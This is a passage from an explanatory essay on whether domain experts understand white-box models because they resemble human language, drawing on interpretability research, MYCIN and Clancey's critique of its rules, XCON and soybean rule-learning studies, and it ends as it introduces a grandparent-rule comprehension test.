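# Why white-box models are easier for experts to comprehend: how close their structure is to human language and reasoning

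## White-box models and the claim that experts can read them

A white-box model is a predictive model whose working parts a person can write out and read, such as a set of decision rules, a decision tree or a weighted sum. Machine learning researchers have long argued that domain experts (people skilled in the model's subject, such as doctors, who may know nothing of machine learning) understand these models readily because they resemble the sentences and reasoning steps that experts already use. A black-box model is one whose workings a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex, as with a neural network that has millions of internal numbers, or because it is secret. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, mention COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, whose proprietary formula the company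 Northpointe keeps secret.

A model here is a procedure that turns measurements of a case into an answer. Each measured quantity, such as a patient's age, is an input. A person can write the procedure, but in machine learning a program usually produces it from past cases with recorded outcomes. This process is called training, and the numbers it sets are the model's parameters.

Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers recognise a small set of models as easy for people to understand: rules, decision trees and linear models. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a conclusion. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the results. The sign of a weight shows whether increasing the input raises or lowers the answer, and its size shows by how much. A neural network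 chains together many units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to further units.

### One decision in four notations

Suppose a hospital gives antibiotics to a patient whose temperature is above 38.5 °C and whose white-cell count is above 12 thousand cells per microlitre of blood. This invented rule can be written in all four notations.

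| Notation | The decision written out |
|---|---|
| Rule | If temperature is above 38.5 and white-cell count is above 12, then treat; otherwise do not treat. |
| Decision tree | Is temperature above 38.5? If no, do not treat. If yes, is white-cell count above 12? If no, do not treat. If yes, treat. |
| Point score | Temperature above 38.5: 1 point. White-cell count above 12: 1 point. Treat at 2 points. |
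| Neural network | A is 1 if 0.8 × temperature − 30.8 is above 0, and otherwise 0. B is 1 if 0.25 × count − 3 is above 0, and otherwise 0. Treat if 1.7 × A + 1.4 × B − 2.5 is above 0. |

Take a patient with a temperature of 39.0 and a count of 10. The second condition of the rule fails, the second question of the tree gets a "no", and the score stops at 1 point. In the network, A is 1 because 31.2 − 30.8 is above 0, B is 0 because 2.5 − 3 is not, and the final sum is 1.7 − 2.5, or −0.8. The answer is "do not treat" every time, and the same agreement holds for every other patient. (The point score is a linear model whose inputs are the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A weighted sum of the raw temperature and the raw count could not do the job, because a very high count would then make up for a normal temperature.)

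The model computes the same thing in all four rows, so any difference in how well a doctor can read them must come from the notation. The claim about experts is therefore about how people write a model down. The example also shows that a neural network is not automatically a black box. A reader can divide 30.8 by 0.8 by hand, recover 38.5, and work out that A stands for fever. Networks in practical use have thousands or billions of such numbers, and nobody has written down what most of their units stand for.

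A network trained on real cases seldom computes something that a short rule could also express. An expert who cannot read the network may therefore be struggling with its notation, or with a relationship that has no short statement in any notation. Comparing a small tree with a large network cannot show which of these is causing the difficulty.

Notation also affects how easily experts can read a white-box model. As Guidotti and colleagues describe, each path from a tree's first question to a conclusion can stand alone as an if-then rule, so the tree above yields three rules. A tree takes every case to exactly one conclusion, but in an unordered set of rules, two rules with opposite conclusions can both match the same patient, so the model needs a way to choose between them. One common remedy is to put the rules in order and use the first one that matches. The fifth rule in such a list then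 applies only when none of the first four match, so a doctor needs to read those four as well to understand it.

### Where the claim comes from

Ryszard Michalski, an early researcher on programs that learn rules from examples, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" in 1983. He wrote that the results of machine learning should be symbolic descriptions that resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert would produce from the same observations. A reader should be able to understand each component as a single piece of information and express it directly in natural language. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) write in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that Michalski tied the postulate to the psychology of human learning and considered it "crucial". They add that later researchers rarely addressed it, except to equate it with keeping models simple.

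Michalski pursued this goal for decades. Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues (2006), in *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering*, presented AQ21, a program meant to give its results in forms "natural to people as they resemble those in which people express knowledge". They emphasized predictive accuracy and understandability equally and called the result a "transparent box".

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, turned the same concern into three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also give its hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than people who studied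 the training data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues write that most modern machine learning satisfies only the weak criterion, and that nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong one before their own trials.

The difficulty with the claim lies in the difference between the second and third criteria. Anyone can check whether a program produces symbols by looking at its output, but finding out whether those symbols help readers requires testing readers. Michalski's postulate omits that step. It requires descriptions like an expert's and assumes that experts will understand them.

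In *Black-Box vs. White-Box* (2019), a practical comparison of the two kinds of model, Octavio Loyola-González wrote that experts in the field of application can usually understand white-box models because these are "closer to the human language". Fürnkranz and colleagues call it conventional wisdom that logical models are more interpretable than others. They also say that the main advantage of rules is a simple logical structure that experts can interpret without any knowledge of machine learning.

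### The argument as premises

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Domain experts state what they know in sentences, and they reason about cases in steps that they can put into words.
2. People understand a new description more easily the more it resembles descriptions they already use.
3. A white-box model, once written out, resembles the experts' sentences and steps, and a complex black-box model does not.
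4. Therefore domain experts understand white-box models more easily than complex black-box models.

The premises are all plausible, but each can fail. The first is doubtful when skill depends on recognition. A radiologist may see at a glance that a shadow is abnormal but struggle to say why, in which case there is no verbal reasoning for a model to resemble.

Loyola-González concedes that rules explain images badly. A photograph enters a model as a grid of numbers, and a rule about those numbers would read "if the brightness of point 4,017 is above 0.6", which is not how a radiologist would describe an image. Guidotti and colleagues make the same point about text. People find images and text perhaps even easier to understand than tables, but a predictive model needs them as strings of numbers, which people find harder, so the recognised white-box models cannot be applied directly to images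 or text.

He also acknowledged that a rule set can have too many rules to read. The third premise gradually fails as rules are added, because each rule still resembles something an expert would say, but the full set becomes longer than any explanation an expert would give or sit through.

His remaining reservation is that an expert may need only an output she can read, whatever produced it. The conclusion would then still hold but matter much less, since a black box with a well-designed report would be enough. However, a doctor reading an explanation attached to a black box needs some assurance that it matches what the black box does, whereas the rule in the table above itself determines the decision. Guidotti and colleagues call the degree of match "fidelity", and for a simpler model built to imitate a black box they measure it as the share of cases on which the two agree. A white-box model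 used directly has no such gap between explanation and model, and that advantage does not depend on any likeness to language.

The second premise, that descriptions closer to human language are easier to comprehend, is a psychological claim that its supporters have often assumed without testing. Wojtusiak and Michalski (2006), in *The Use of Compound Attributes in AQ Learning*, compare two ways of describing the weather: "windy=yes & cloudy=yes & humid=yes" and "weather: windy & cloudy & humid". The second is shorter and closer to speech. Their program converts its rules into that form to maximise their similarity to natural language, which they say improves comprehensibility. They may well be right, but they give only worked examples and report no test on readers.

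### Four kinds of likeness

In this argument, "resembles" can mean at least four things: the model uses familiar words, has a sentence-like form, follows steps like those of human reasoning, or is small enough to fit in working memory. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

Loyola-González illustrates the use of familiar words with three patterns about the weather. The first describes the temperature by numeric limits, the second replaces the limits with "hot", and the third uses "very hot". All three are white-box patterns, so even white-box patterns vary in how closely they resemble human language. Michalski and colleagues also argue for familiar words over numbers, using a weather forecast as their example. For everyday decisions, they say, knowing that next week will be sunny and warm is usually enough, and often better than having a list of temperatures.

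Doctors can interpret a rule written in words differently. The hospital's rule could read "if the patient has a fever and a raised white-cell count, treat", which sounds like something one doctor tells another. But one doctor may put the line for fever at 38.0 and another at 38.5, so they would reach different answers for a patient at 38.2. Numeric limits prevent that disagreement but sound less like speech. A designer can print the limits beside the words, though this makes the sentence longer.

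Of the ways a model can resemble human language and reasoning, sentence form is the easiest for a machine to produce. Wojtusiak and Michalski give an example in which the program AQ21 learned a rule about house prices from six cheap houses and seven more expensive ones. They paraphrase it in English: a house is low-cost if it has two bedrooms and the master bedroom is small and has no balcony. Anyone can understand that rule, but a rule in the same form is harder to understand when its terms are unfamiliar. Michalski and colleagues ran the same program on gene measurements from children's brain tumours and translated the result into one long English sentence, which says that a patient's cancer is likely to have spread if the expression of Gene-1611 is below one threshold, that of Gene-1036 is between two others, and so on. The sentence is grammatical, and it may be informative to a geneticist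 who knows that Gene-1611 is interferon gamma, but most other readers won't know what the gene labels mean.

AQ21 prints beside each condition how many patients with and without spreading tumours satisfied it. The training set held only 16 distinct cases with spreading tumours and 12 without. The English translation also leaves out these counts and has only the word "likely", so its readers know less about how far to trust the rule than readers of the code do.

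Another system, presented in *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2021), learns rules as a logic program and translates them into English. The translation depends on someone first supplying an English reading for every predicate, meaning every named property or relation in the rules. This works well for the measured properties of a tumour, but the learning program also invents properties to handle exceptions, and the translator can only number these. In the English output, a tumour is malignant if its clump thickness is above 3 and at most 4, "unless abnormal condition 1 applies and abnormal condition 2 applies". To find out what abnormal condition 1 is, a pathologist has to look further down for the rule that defines it by ranges for the uniformity of cell shape and for the nucleoli, and even then she may know of no medical idea that matches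 it.

Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate "public" for a group of people if it belongs to the background knowledge of each of them, and "private" otherwise. On this definition, whether a name is familiar depends on who is reading it, so the same printed rule can be clear to pathologists but not to the hospital's managers.

A model that is close to human language may still not follow the steps of human reasoning. A decision tree is structured like a consultation, in which each question depends on the previous answer. But the training program usually picks the first question for how well it splits the past cases, so the tree may start with a laboratory value where a doctor would start by taking the patient's temperature. According to Guidotti and colleagues, the text of a rule doesn't immediately show which condition matters most, whereas a question's position in a tree gives some clue.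 The arithmetic of a point score doesn't resemble a consultation or a spoken argument very closely, though people do count up reasons for and against.

Researchers have written most about the likeness in size. In a 1956 psychology paper, George Miller put the span of immediate memory at seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in 2001 and lowered the figure to about four for items that people cannot rehearse or group together. Both counted in "chunks", units that a person's knowledge has already joined into one, so Michalski's demand that each component be a single piece of information fits the psychology well. For a doctor, "fever" is one chunk. The first of AQ21's tumour rules has three gene names and four numeric limits, which makes seven items before the conclusion. Only a reader who knows the genes could group them into fewer chunks.

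These figures apply when a reader must keep several things in mind at once, as when the fifth rule in an ordered list applies only if the first four do not, or when an experimenter takes the page away before the test. A rule can be longer than the figures suggest if the reader has the page in front of her, because she need not hold the whole rule in her head.

Michie proposed a subtler idea of size, which he called the human window. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a program suits human understanding when it balances how much one must store against how much one must compute. The hospital's decision shows why both matter. It could be written as a table with a row for each combination of temperature, from 35.0 to 42.0 in tenths of a degree, and whole count, from 1 to 30. Using this table of 2,130 rows would take no calculation, but nobody would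 learn anything by reading it. The network version has only three short lines but requires a good deal of arithmetic. The rule falls between them, with less to store than the table and less to compute than the network.

Most research uses cruder measures. Guidotti and colleagues list the depth of a tree, the number of nonzero weights in a linear model, and the number of conditions in a set of rules, and they describe this practice as a rough approximation. AQ21 goes a little further. It first searches for high-quality rules and then selects the simpler ones, scoring each logical operation for complexity. By default, an "and" adds 4 points and an "or" between rules adds 10. These values are the designers' estimate of how much each operation burdens a reader.

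The effective size of a model also depends on how much of it the reader needs. A decision tree with ten questions on every path has 1,023 questions and 1,024 conclusions, too many for anyone to understand as a whole. But a doctor using it for a single patient follows one path and reads only ten conditions. Guidotti and colleagues call understanding the entire logic of a model global interpretability, and understanding the reasons for one decision local interpretability. A white-box model can be too large to be globally interpretable and still be locally interpretable.

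People may not always accept smaller models more readily. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules in four subject areas from 390 people recruited online. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones. They measured plausibility, which is how readily a reader accepts a rule as an explanation. A person can find a long rule convincing and still apply it wrongly, so the result is evidence against the belief that readers prefer short rules, but it doesn't show whether readers understand short rules better.

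### What a reader can do with a model

The argument's conclusion also contains a vague word, "understand". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton partly clarified it by distinguishing three levels of transparency. A whole model is transparent if a person can take it in at once and work through every step from inputs to output in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that one can state. Its training algorithm is transparent if one understands how it behaves, for instance that it will always settle on the same solution.

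The hospital's rule passes at the first two levels. The little network passes at the first because anyone can do the sums, but it passes at the second only once somebody has worked out that A means fever. Size matters a great deal at the first level, where Lipton argued that a large enough linear model or set of rules fails just as a network does. The transparency of the training algorithm matters to the people who build models but has little bearing on whether experts can read them, since a doctor can know that training always settles on one solution without knowing which patients the model is wrong about.

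Lipton's levels describe the model, but a reader's comprehension depends on what she can do after studying it. Writers on the subject tend to conflate four abilities: simulating the model, which means working out by hand what it will output for a given case; describing to a colleague, in her own words, what drives its answers; spotting its errors; and correcting it.

Experimenters have good reason to favour simulation because its answers can be marked right or wrong. Muggleton and colleagues base their definition of comprehensibility on school comprehension tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people classify new examples after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a comparative version, in which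 one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it.

However, a reader can simulate a model correctly without noticing anything wrong with it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is easy to apply correctly, but it is nonsense. They use a separate term, justifiability, for how well a model fits what the user already knows, and they treat comprehension as a precondition because a user has to understand a model before checking it. This is probably the best reason to care whether experts can read models, because a doctor knows things that are not in the data and can use them to check a model only if she can read it.

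The hospital's rule contains an error of this kind. Suppose a patient who has recently had chemotherapy arrives with a temperature of 39.0 and a white-cell count of 0.4. The second condition fails, so the answer is "do not treat", but fever in a patient with almost no white cells is an emergency that needs antibiotics immediately. A reader who simulates the rule will get "do not treat" and score full marks for comprehension, and describing the rule as "treat feverish patients whose blood shows signs of infection" makes it sound sensible. To see the problem, a reader has to ask which feverish patients have a low count, and the rule's resemblance to ordinary good practice could make her less likely to ask.

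Once the expert has seen the mistake, she has to repair it, and the repair also differs between notations. In the rule version, she adds a second rule for a temperature above 38.5 with a count below 1, and moves "otherwise do not treat" to the end so that it applies when neither rule does. In the tree, she replaces the outcome after the second "no" with another question. In the point score, she adds a third line that gives one point for a count below 1, and she can leave the cut-off unchanged. In the network, she adds a third unit that switches on when the count is below 1, with a weight in the final sum above 0.8 and no higher than 2.5. To find those limits, she must first have worked out what A, B and the 2.5 are for.

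## MYCIN: medical rules that could be printed as English

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Researchers at Stanford University began work on it in 1972. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, called it "the granddaddy of expert systems", which are programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. It is a favourable case for the argument that experts understand white-box models because the models resemble the way experts speak. Infectious disease specialists supplied MYCIN's rules, whereas a program that learns rules from data has to produce readable ones without that help.

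### One rule in code and in English

The team stored each rule in LISP, a programming language, and MYCIN could print the same rule in English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show Rule 009 both ways:

| Part of the rule | Internal form | English that MYCIN printed |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
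| Second condition | (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS) | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800) | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is working on, TALLY for how certain the conditions are, and 800 for a strength of 0.8. A gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative, and a coccus is a round bacterium. Doctors know these terms, so the printed rule resembles medical speech in both its words and its sentence structure.

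MYCIN produced the English from templates. The team built all the rules from about 60 functions and wrote an English phrase with blanks for each function. To print a rule, MYCIN filled in the blanks. Nobody had to translate a new rule made from existing functions, and the English could not become outdated when a rule changed, a common problem with hand-written documentation.

### Working backwards from a goal

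MYCIN started with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and collected every rule whose conclusion was relevant to it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which the program pursued in the same way. When no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN tries to identify a bacterium labelled ORGANISM-1, which is gram-negative and rod-shaped. Rule 009 fails because it requires a round bacterium. Rule 003 could identify the organism but requires its category, so finding the category becomes a goal. Rule 037 can supply the category if four conditions hold: the organism is gram-negative, it is a rod, it is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch it in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three. No rule settles the fourth, so the program asks the doctor whether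 the patient caught the infection in hospital.

Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints Rule 037. It lists the three established conditions separately from the open one and gives the rule's conclusion that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and prints Rule 003 to show that it needs the category to find the identity. The doctor can also type HOW and the number of a condition. For the condition about oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which supported "facultative" with a strength of 0.8. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

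MYCIN's explanations consist of the rules and goals the program actually uses, so a doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can find the rule that led to it.

### Combining uncertain rules

Most medical rules hold only some of the time, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Edward Shortliffe set out the method in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976). For a single rule, MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the strength of the rule. If the doctor says that the patient definitely did not catch the infection in hospital, the weakest condition of Rule 037 is the one about oxygen, at 0.8. The rule's strength is also 0.8, so its conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

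When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b × (1 − a)

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the second rule closes a fraction b of the gap between a and certainty, which is 1. For example, in adults with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, one rule supports *E. coli* as the cause with strength 0.4 if the patient takes steroids, and another supports it with strength 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic. If both apply, the combined support is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.52, in either order. In Shortliffe's original model, evidence against a conclusion combines in the same way, and the program subtracts that total from the support.

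A doctor can check all of this on paper. In principle, she can also change one piece without being a programmer, which was the strongest argument for the design. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that infectious disease experts could easily update and correct the system's knowledge. If a specialist thought 0.8 was too high for Rule 009, she could point to that number, and the team could lower it without changing the code that ran the consultation.

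The team did keep the rules current. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, mention a patient whose recommended treatment, a low dose of one antifungal drug combined with another, had appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals. They say MYCIN performed well partly because it was more up to date than any textbook. But the people making these updates had MYCIN's programmers at hand. Neither paper describes a trial in which outside doctors tried to edit the rules.

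### A blinded test of the advice

Yu and colleagues tested the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received as a tenth prescription for each case.

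Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which they received in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if a specialist considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Cases out of 10 in which most judges accepted the prescription | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
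|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so the test is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it outperformed them. The judges also disagreed with each other. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges made the same choice, but the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

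The evaluation showed that readable rules could produce expert-level advice, which matters because a readable model is of little use if its advice is bad. It did not measure comprehension, because the judges rated the prescriptions without seeing the rules. A black box that prescribed the same drugs would have earned the same 65%. Yu and colleagues also left open whether practising doctors would accept the program.

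### What the rules left out

Scott and colleagues considered printing a rule a sufficient explanation, provided that the rule adequately showed why the program acted. William Clancey, one of the co-authors, came to doubt that MYCIN's rules met this condition when he built GUIDON, a program that used the specialists' rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his article "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", Clancey (1983) traced the problem to knowledge that the rule authors had used but had not written down.

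Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can apply it, and the only technical word is the name of an antibiotic. Yet Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand.

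The rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children includes the first and last steps of an argument but omits the middle. Tetracycline settles in a child's growing bones through a chemical process called chelation and permanently blackens the teeth. People don't want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug in young children.

If a six-year-old has an infection that may kill her and tetracycline is the drug to treat it, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can weigh stained teeth against her life and decide to break it. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether the drug would stain her teeth or stop her heart. Clancey's chapter gives the age limit as 8 and his later notes give it as 7, and the reader likewise cannot judge from the rule whether the difference matters.

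Writing down every step would not be practical either, because a full explanation of tetracycline would soon require the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already have. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic involve an unwanted change in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or discoloured teeth, and a student who learns that tetracycline discolours teeth seldom needs to be told how.

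Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they did not seem to be describing steps they consciously took. The specialists had therefore not been withholding the reasons behind the rule. It matched what an expert uses in daily practice, where those reasons are also missing. Resembling expert speech is thus less of an advantage than it first appears, because experts leave out a great deal when they talk to one another.

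Domain experts, unlike students, can supply the medical reasons behind MYCIN's rules from their own training, and Clancey's evidence comes mostly from teaching and from his own struggles as a newcomer to medicine. But some conditions in the rules were there to control the program, and medical training doesn't help experts recognise them.

His example is Rule 535, which has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is older than 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the rule supports two bacteria as possible causes, one of them *E. coli*. The conditions look alike, but only the one about alcoholism is evidence about the bacteria. The first three establish the context, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it investigates what kind. The age condition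 merely stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A doctor who read the age condition as medical knowledge would conclude that drinking affects the likely cause of meningitis only after the age of 17.

In ordinary logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, so a reader has no reason to look for a strategy in it. The order of the rules misleads in the opposite way, because it looks deliberate but isn't. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal by number, and the numbers reflected only when the rules had been entered. In one consultation reproduced by Clancey, the program asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, a throat condition, ear infections, a missing spleen and burns. Doctors, by contrast, usually choose a question to test a particular suspicion. Typing WHY would not reveal that the order was arbitrary, because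 MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the information and could not explain why it was asking at that point.

The missing reasons also affect the arithmetic. According to Clancey, steroids and alcoholism both make *E. coli* more likely because they weaken the patient's defences, but neither rule includes this reason. A doctor who sees 0.4 and 0.2 cannot tell whether she has two separate grounds for suspicion or the same one twice, and the formula gives 0.52 in either case. It is also unclear what the numbers measure. Clancey says that in rules about causes, they combined how probable an organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. "Strongly suggestive evidence" could therefore mean that an organism was likely, or that it was less likely but dangerous to miss.

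All this made the rules hard to change as well as to learn from. When Clancey's group reorganised them, it spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual conditions were for. Over time, the term "significant" had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The advice stayed correct, but the rules that used the term had become vague.

Another rule is a table that gives certainty factors for several types of meningitis at five levels of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summarized it for Clancey in one sentence, saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Clancey argued that a physician new to MYCIN would need an explanation of why the table was correct before daring to edit it. This is a builder's judgment rather than an experimental result, but it challenges the claim that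 experts could easily make their own corrections.

### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey's remedy was to store three further kinds of knowledge outside the medical rules. Strategy is the plan for choosing what to pursue next. Structure is how diseases and findings are grouped, which lets a plan refer to "the unusual causes" without listing them. Support is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

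He and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which made the strategy and structure explicit. Its strategic rules contain no medical knowledge. One of them tells the program to pursue the unusual causes of a disease, if there are any. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up which bacteria are labelled "unusual causes" and considers each of them. A low white-cell count would be relevant to some of these, but the program, like a physician, first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defences. NEOMYCIN expresses this plan in a sentence that a teacher can state and a student can apply to another disease, whereas a student using MYCIN could at best have guessed it from the sequence of questions.

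NEOMYCIN did not store justifications, and Clancey remarked that none of the expert systems he surveyed represented them. But his group wrote a separate demonstration program that related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection: the organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their weakened defences leave them open to infection. The reader still had to know that these bacteria normally live in the mouth and reach the brain through the blood.

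Clancey thought that rewriting the medical rules as full causal arguments would not have worked as well. Doctors can seldom confirm each step of an infection, and an expert who went back to first principles for every ordinary case would be slow. A short rule is better for everyday use, though the full argument helps people who are learning or revising the rule. He later claimed less for the full argument. In his 1993 notes, he describes justifications as design rationales, written after the fact, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it but do not prove the rule correct.

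### Thousands of rules at Digital Equipment

Unlike MYCIN, XCON, a rule-based program at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, was too large for a research group to maintain. *R1* (McDermott, 1981), which uses the program's original name, describes how it took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's factories used XCON regularly from January 1980, when it had about 750 rules.

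Seven years later XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 rules a week. XCON still configured computers satisfactorily but had become increasingly difficult to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

Individual rules were no harder to read than before, but anyone changing one had to consider which others might now conflict with it, and no one could know them all. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, wrote that the most serious drawback of the approach was the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent. They added that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and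 let its maintainers specialise. Each person then had a manageable amount to understand, but somebody still had to know how the modules fitted together.

Wright and colleagues were describing a rival design, which they had built for telephone equipment at AT&T, so they had an interest in making it look better. Their comparison still shows that rapid change alone cannot account for XCON's difficulties, because some of their products changed nearly as fast as Digital's. Their system kept product descriptions in one place. They report that product experts could follow these descriptions with a little help from someone who knew the notation, and often corrected misunderstandings while reading through them with the developers. The experts did the checking that required knowledge of the product, while the computer automatically looked for contradictions between descriptions.

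## Learned logic rules put to a comprehension test

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases in Illinois. Plant pathologists supplied one set by describing how they made their diagnoses, much as specialists had supplied MYCIN's rules. A program learned the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed.

In 1983 Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave the results for 340 cases:

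| Measure | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease among their suggestions, but ranked it first much less often. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie cite an earlier soybean experiment (1976) in which an expert's hand-written rules were 83% accurate and learned rules over 99%. They call such experts "subarticulate", meaning that the experts cannot fully state what they know but can supply good examples of it. (Michie declared that he was a director of a company that sold rule-learning software.) Clancey's physicians had the same difficulty, and both cases are evidence against the premise that experts can put their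 reasoning into words.

Part of the gap may come from how the program, PLANT/ds, applied the rules. It scored how well a plant fitted each rule instead of checking whether all the conditions held. In the experts' rule for powdery mildew, three significant signs make up 80% of the score: the time of year, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper leaf surface. Two confirming signs, low rainfall and normal or above-normal temperature, make up the other 20%. A plant with all three significant signs and one confirming sign scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The learned rules had no such weighting. The researchers chose a scoring method and a cut-off for each set of rules by experiment, so the accuracies reflect the scoring methods as well as the rules. *PLANT/ds Revisited* (Uhrik, 1982) argues that the program mishandled incomplete data with both sets.

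The weighting also made the experts' rules closer to how pathologists talk, since pathologists regard some symptoms as more telling than others. The learned rules contained only conditions joined by "and" and "or". Michalski and colleagues remark that expert knowledge written in that form can become very long and have no direct relationship to the experts' own descriptions.

The learned rule for purple seed stain shows how odd the result can look. It has two alternatives, one listing eight conditions, among them normal plant height and minor damage, and the other requiring only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. The program can therefore diagnose purple seed stain in a plant whose seeds are not purple, presumably because no other disease in the examples produced that combination. A pathologist would understand every term in the rule but would still wonder why anyone would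 diagnose the disease that way.

Readable rules did help one outsider find an error. Marion Edwards, who reanalysed the soybean data around 1990, noticed that the experts' rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. She concluded that either the experts' rule or the data must be wrong, in a note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on to a public data collection in *Soybean data explanation*. She could not tell from the rules which was wrong, and two versions of the data also disagreed about the rainfall. She also failed to reproduce the published results for the experts' rules, but she was using a public copy that differed from the original data.

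### The grandparent rule

The soybean rules were tested for accuracy, but nobody tested whether readers understood them. Muggleton and colleagues tested comprehension with rules from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that deals with relations between things. A rule defining "grandparent", for example, has to mention three people, while each soybean rule describes a single plant.

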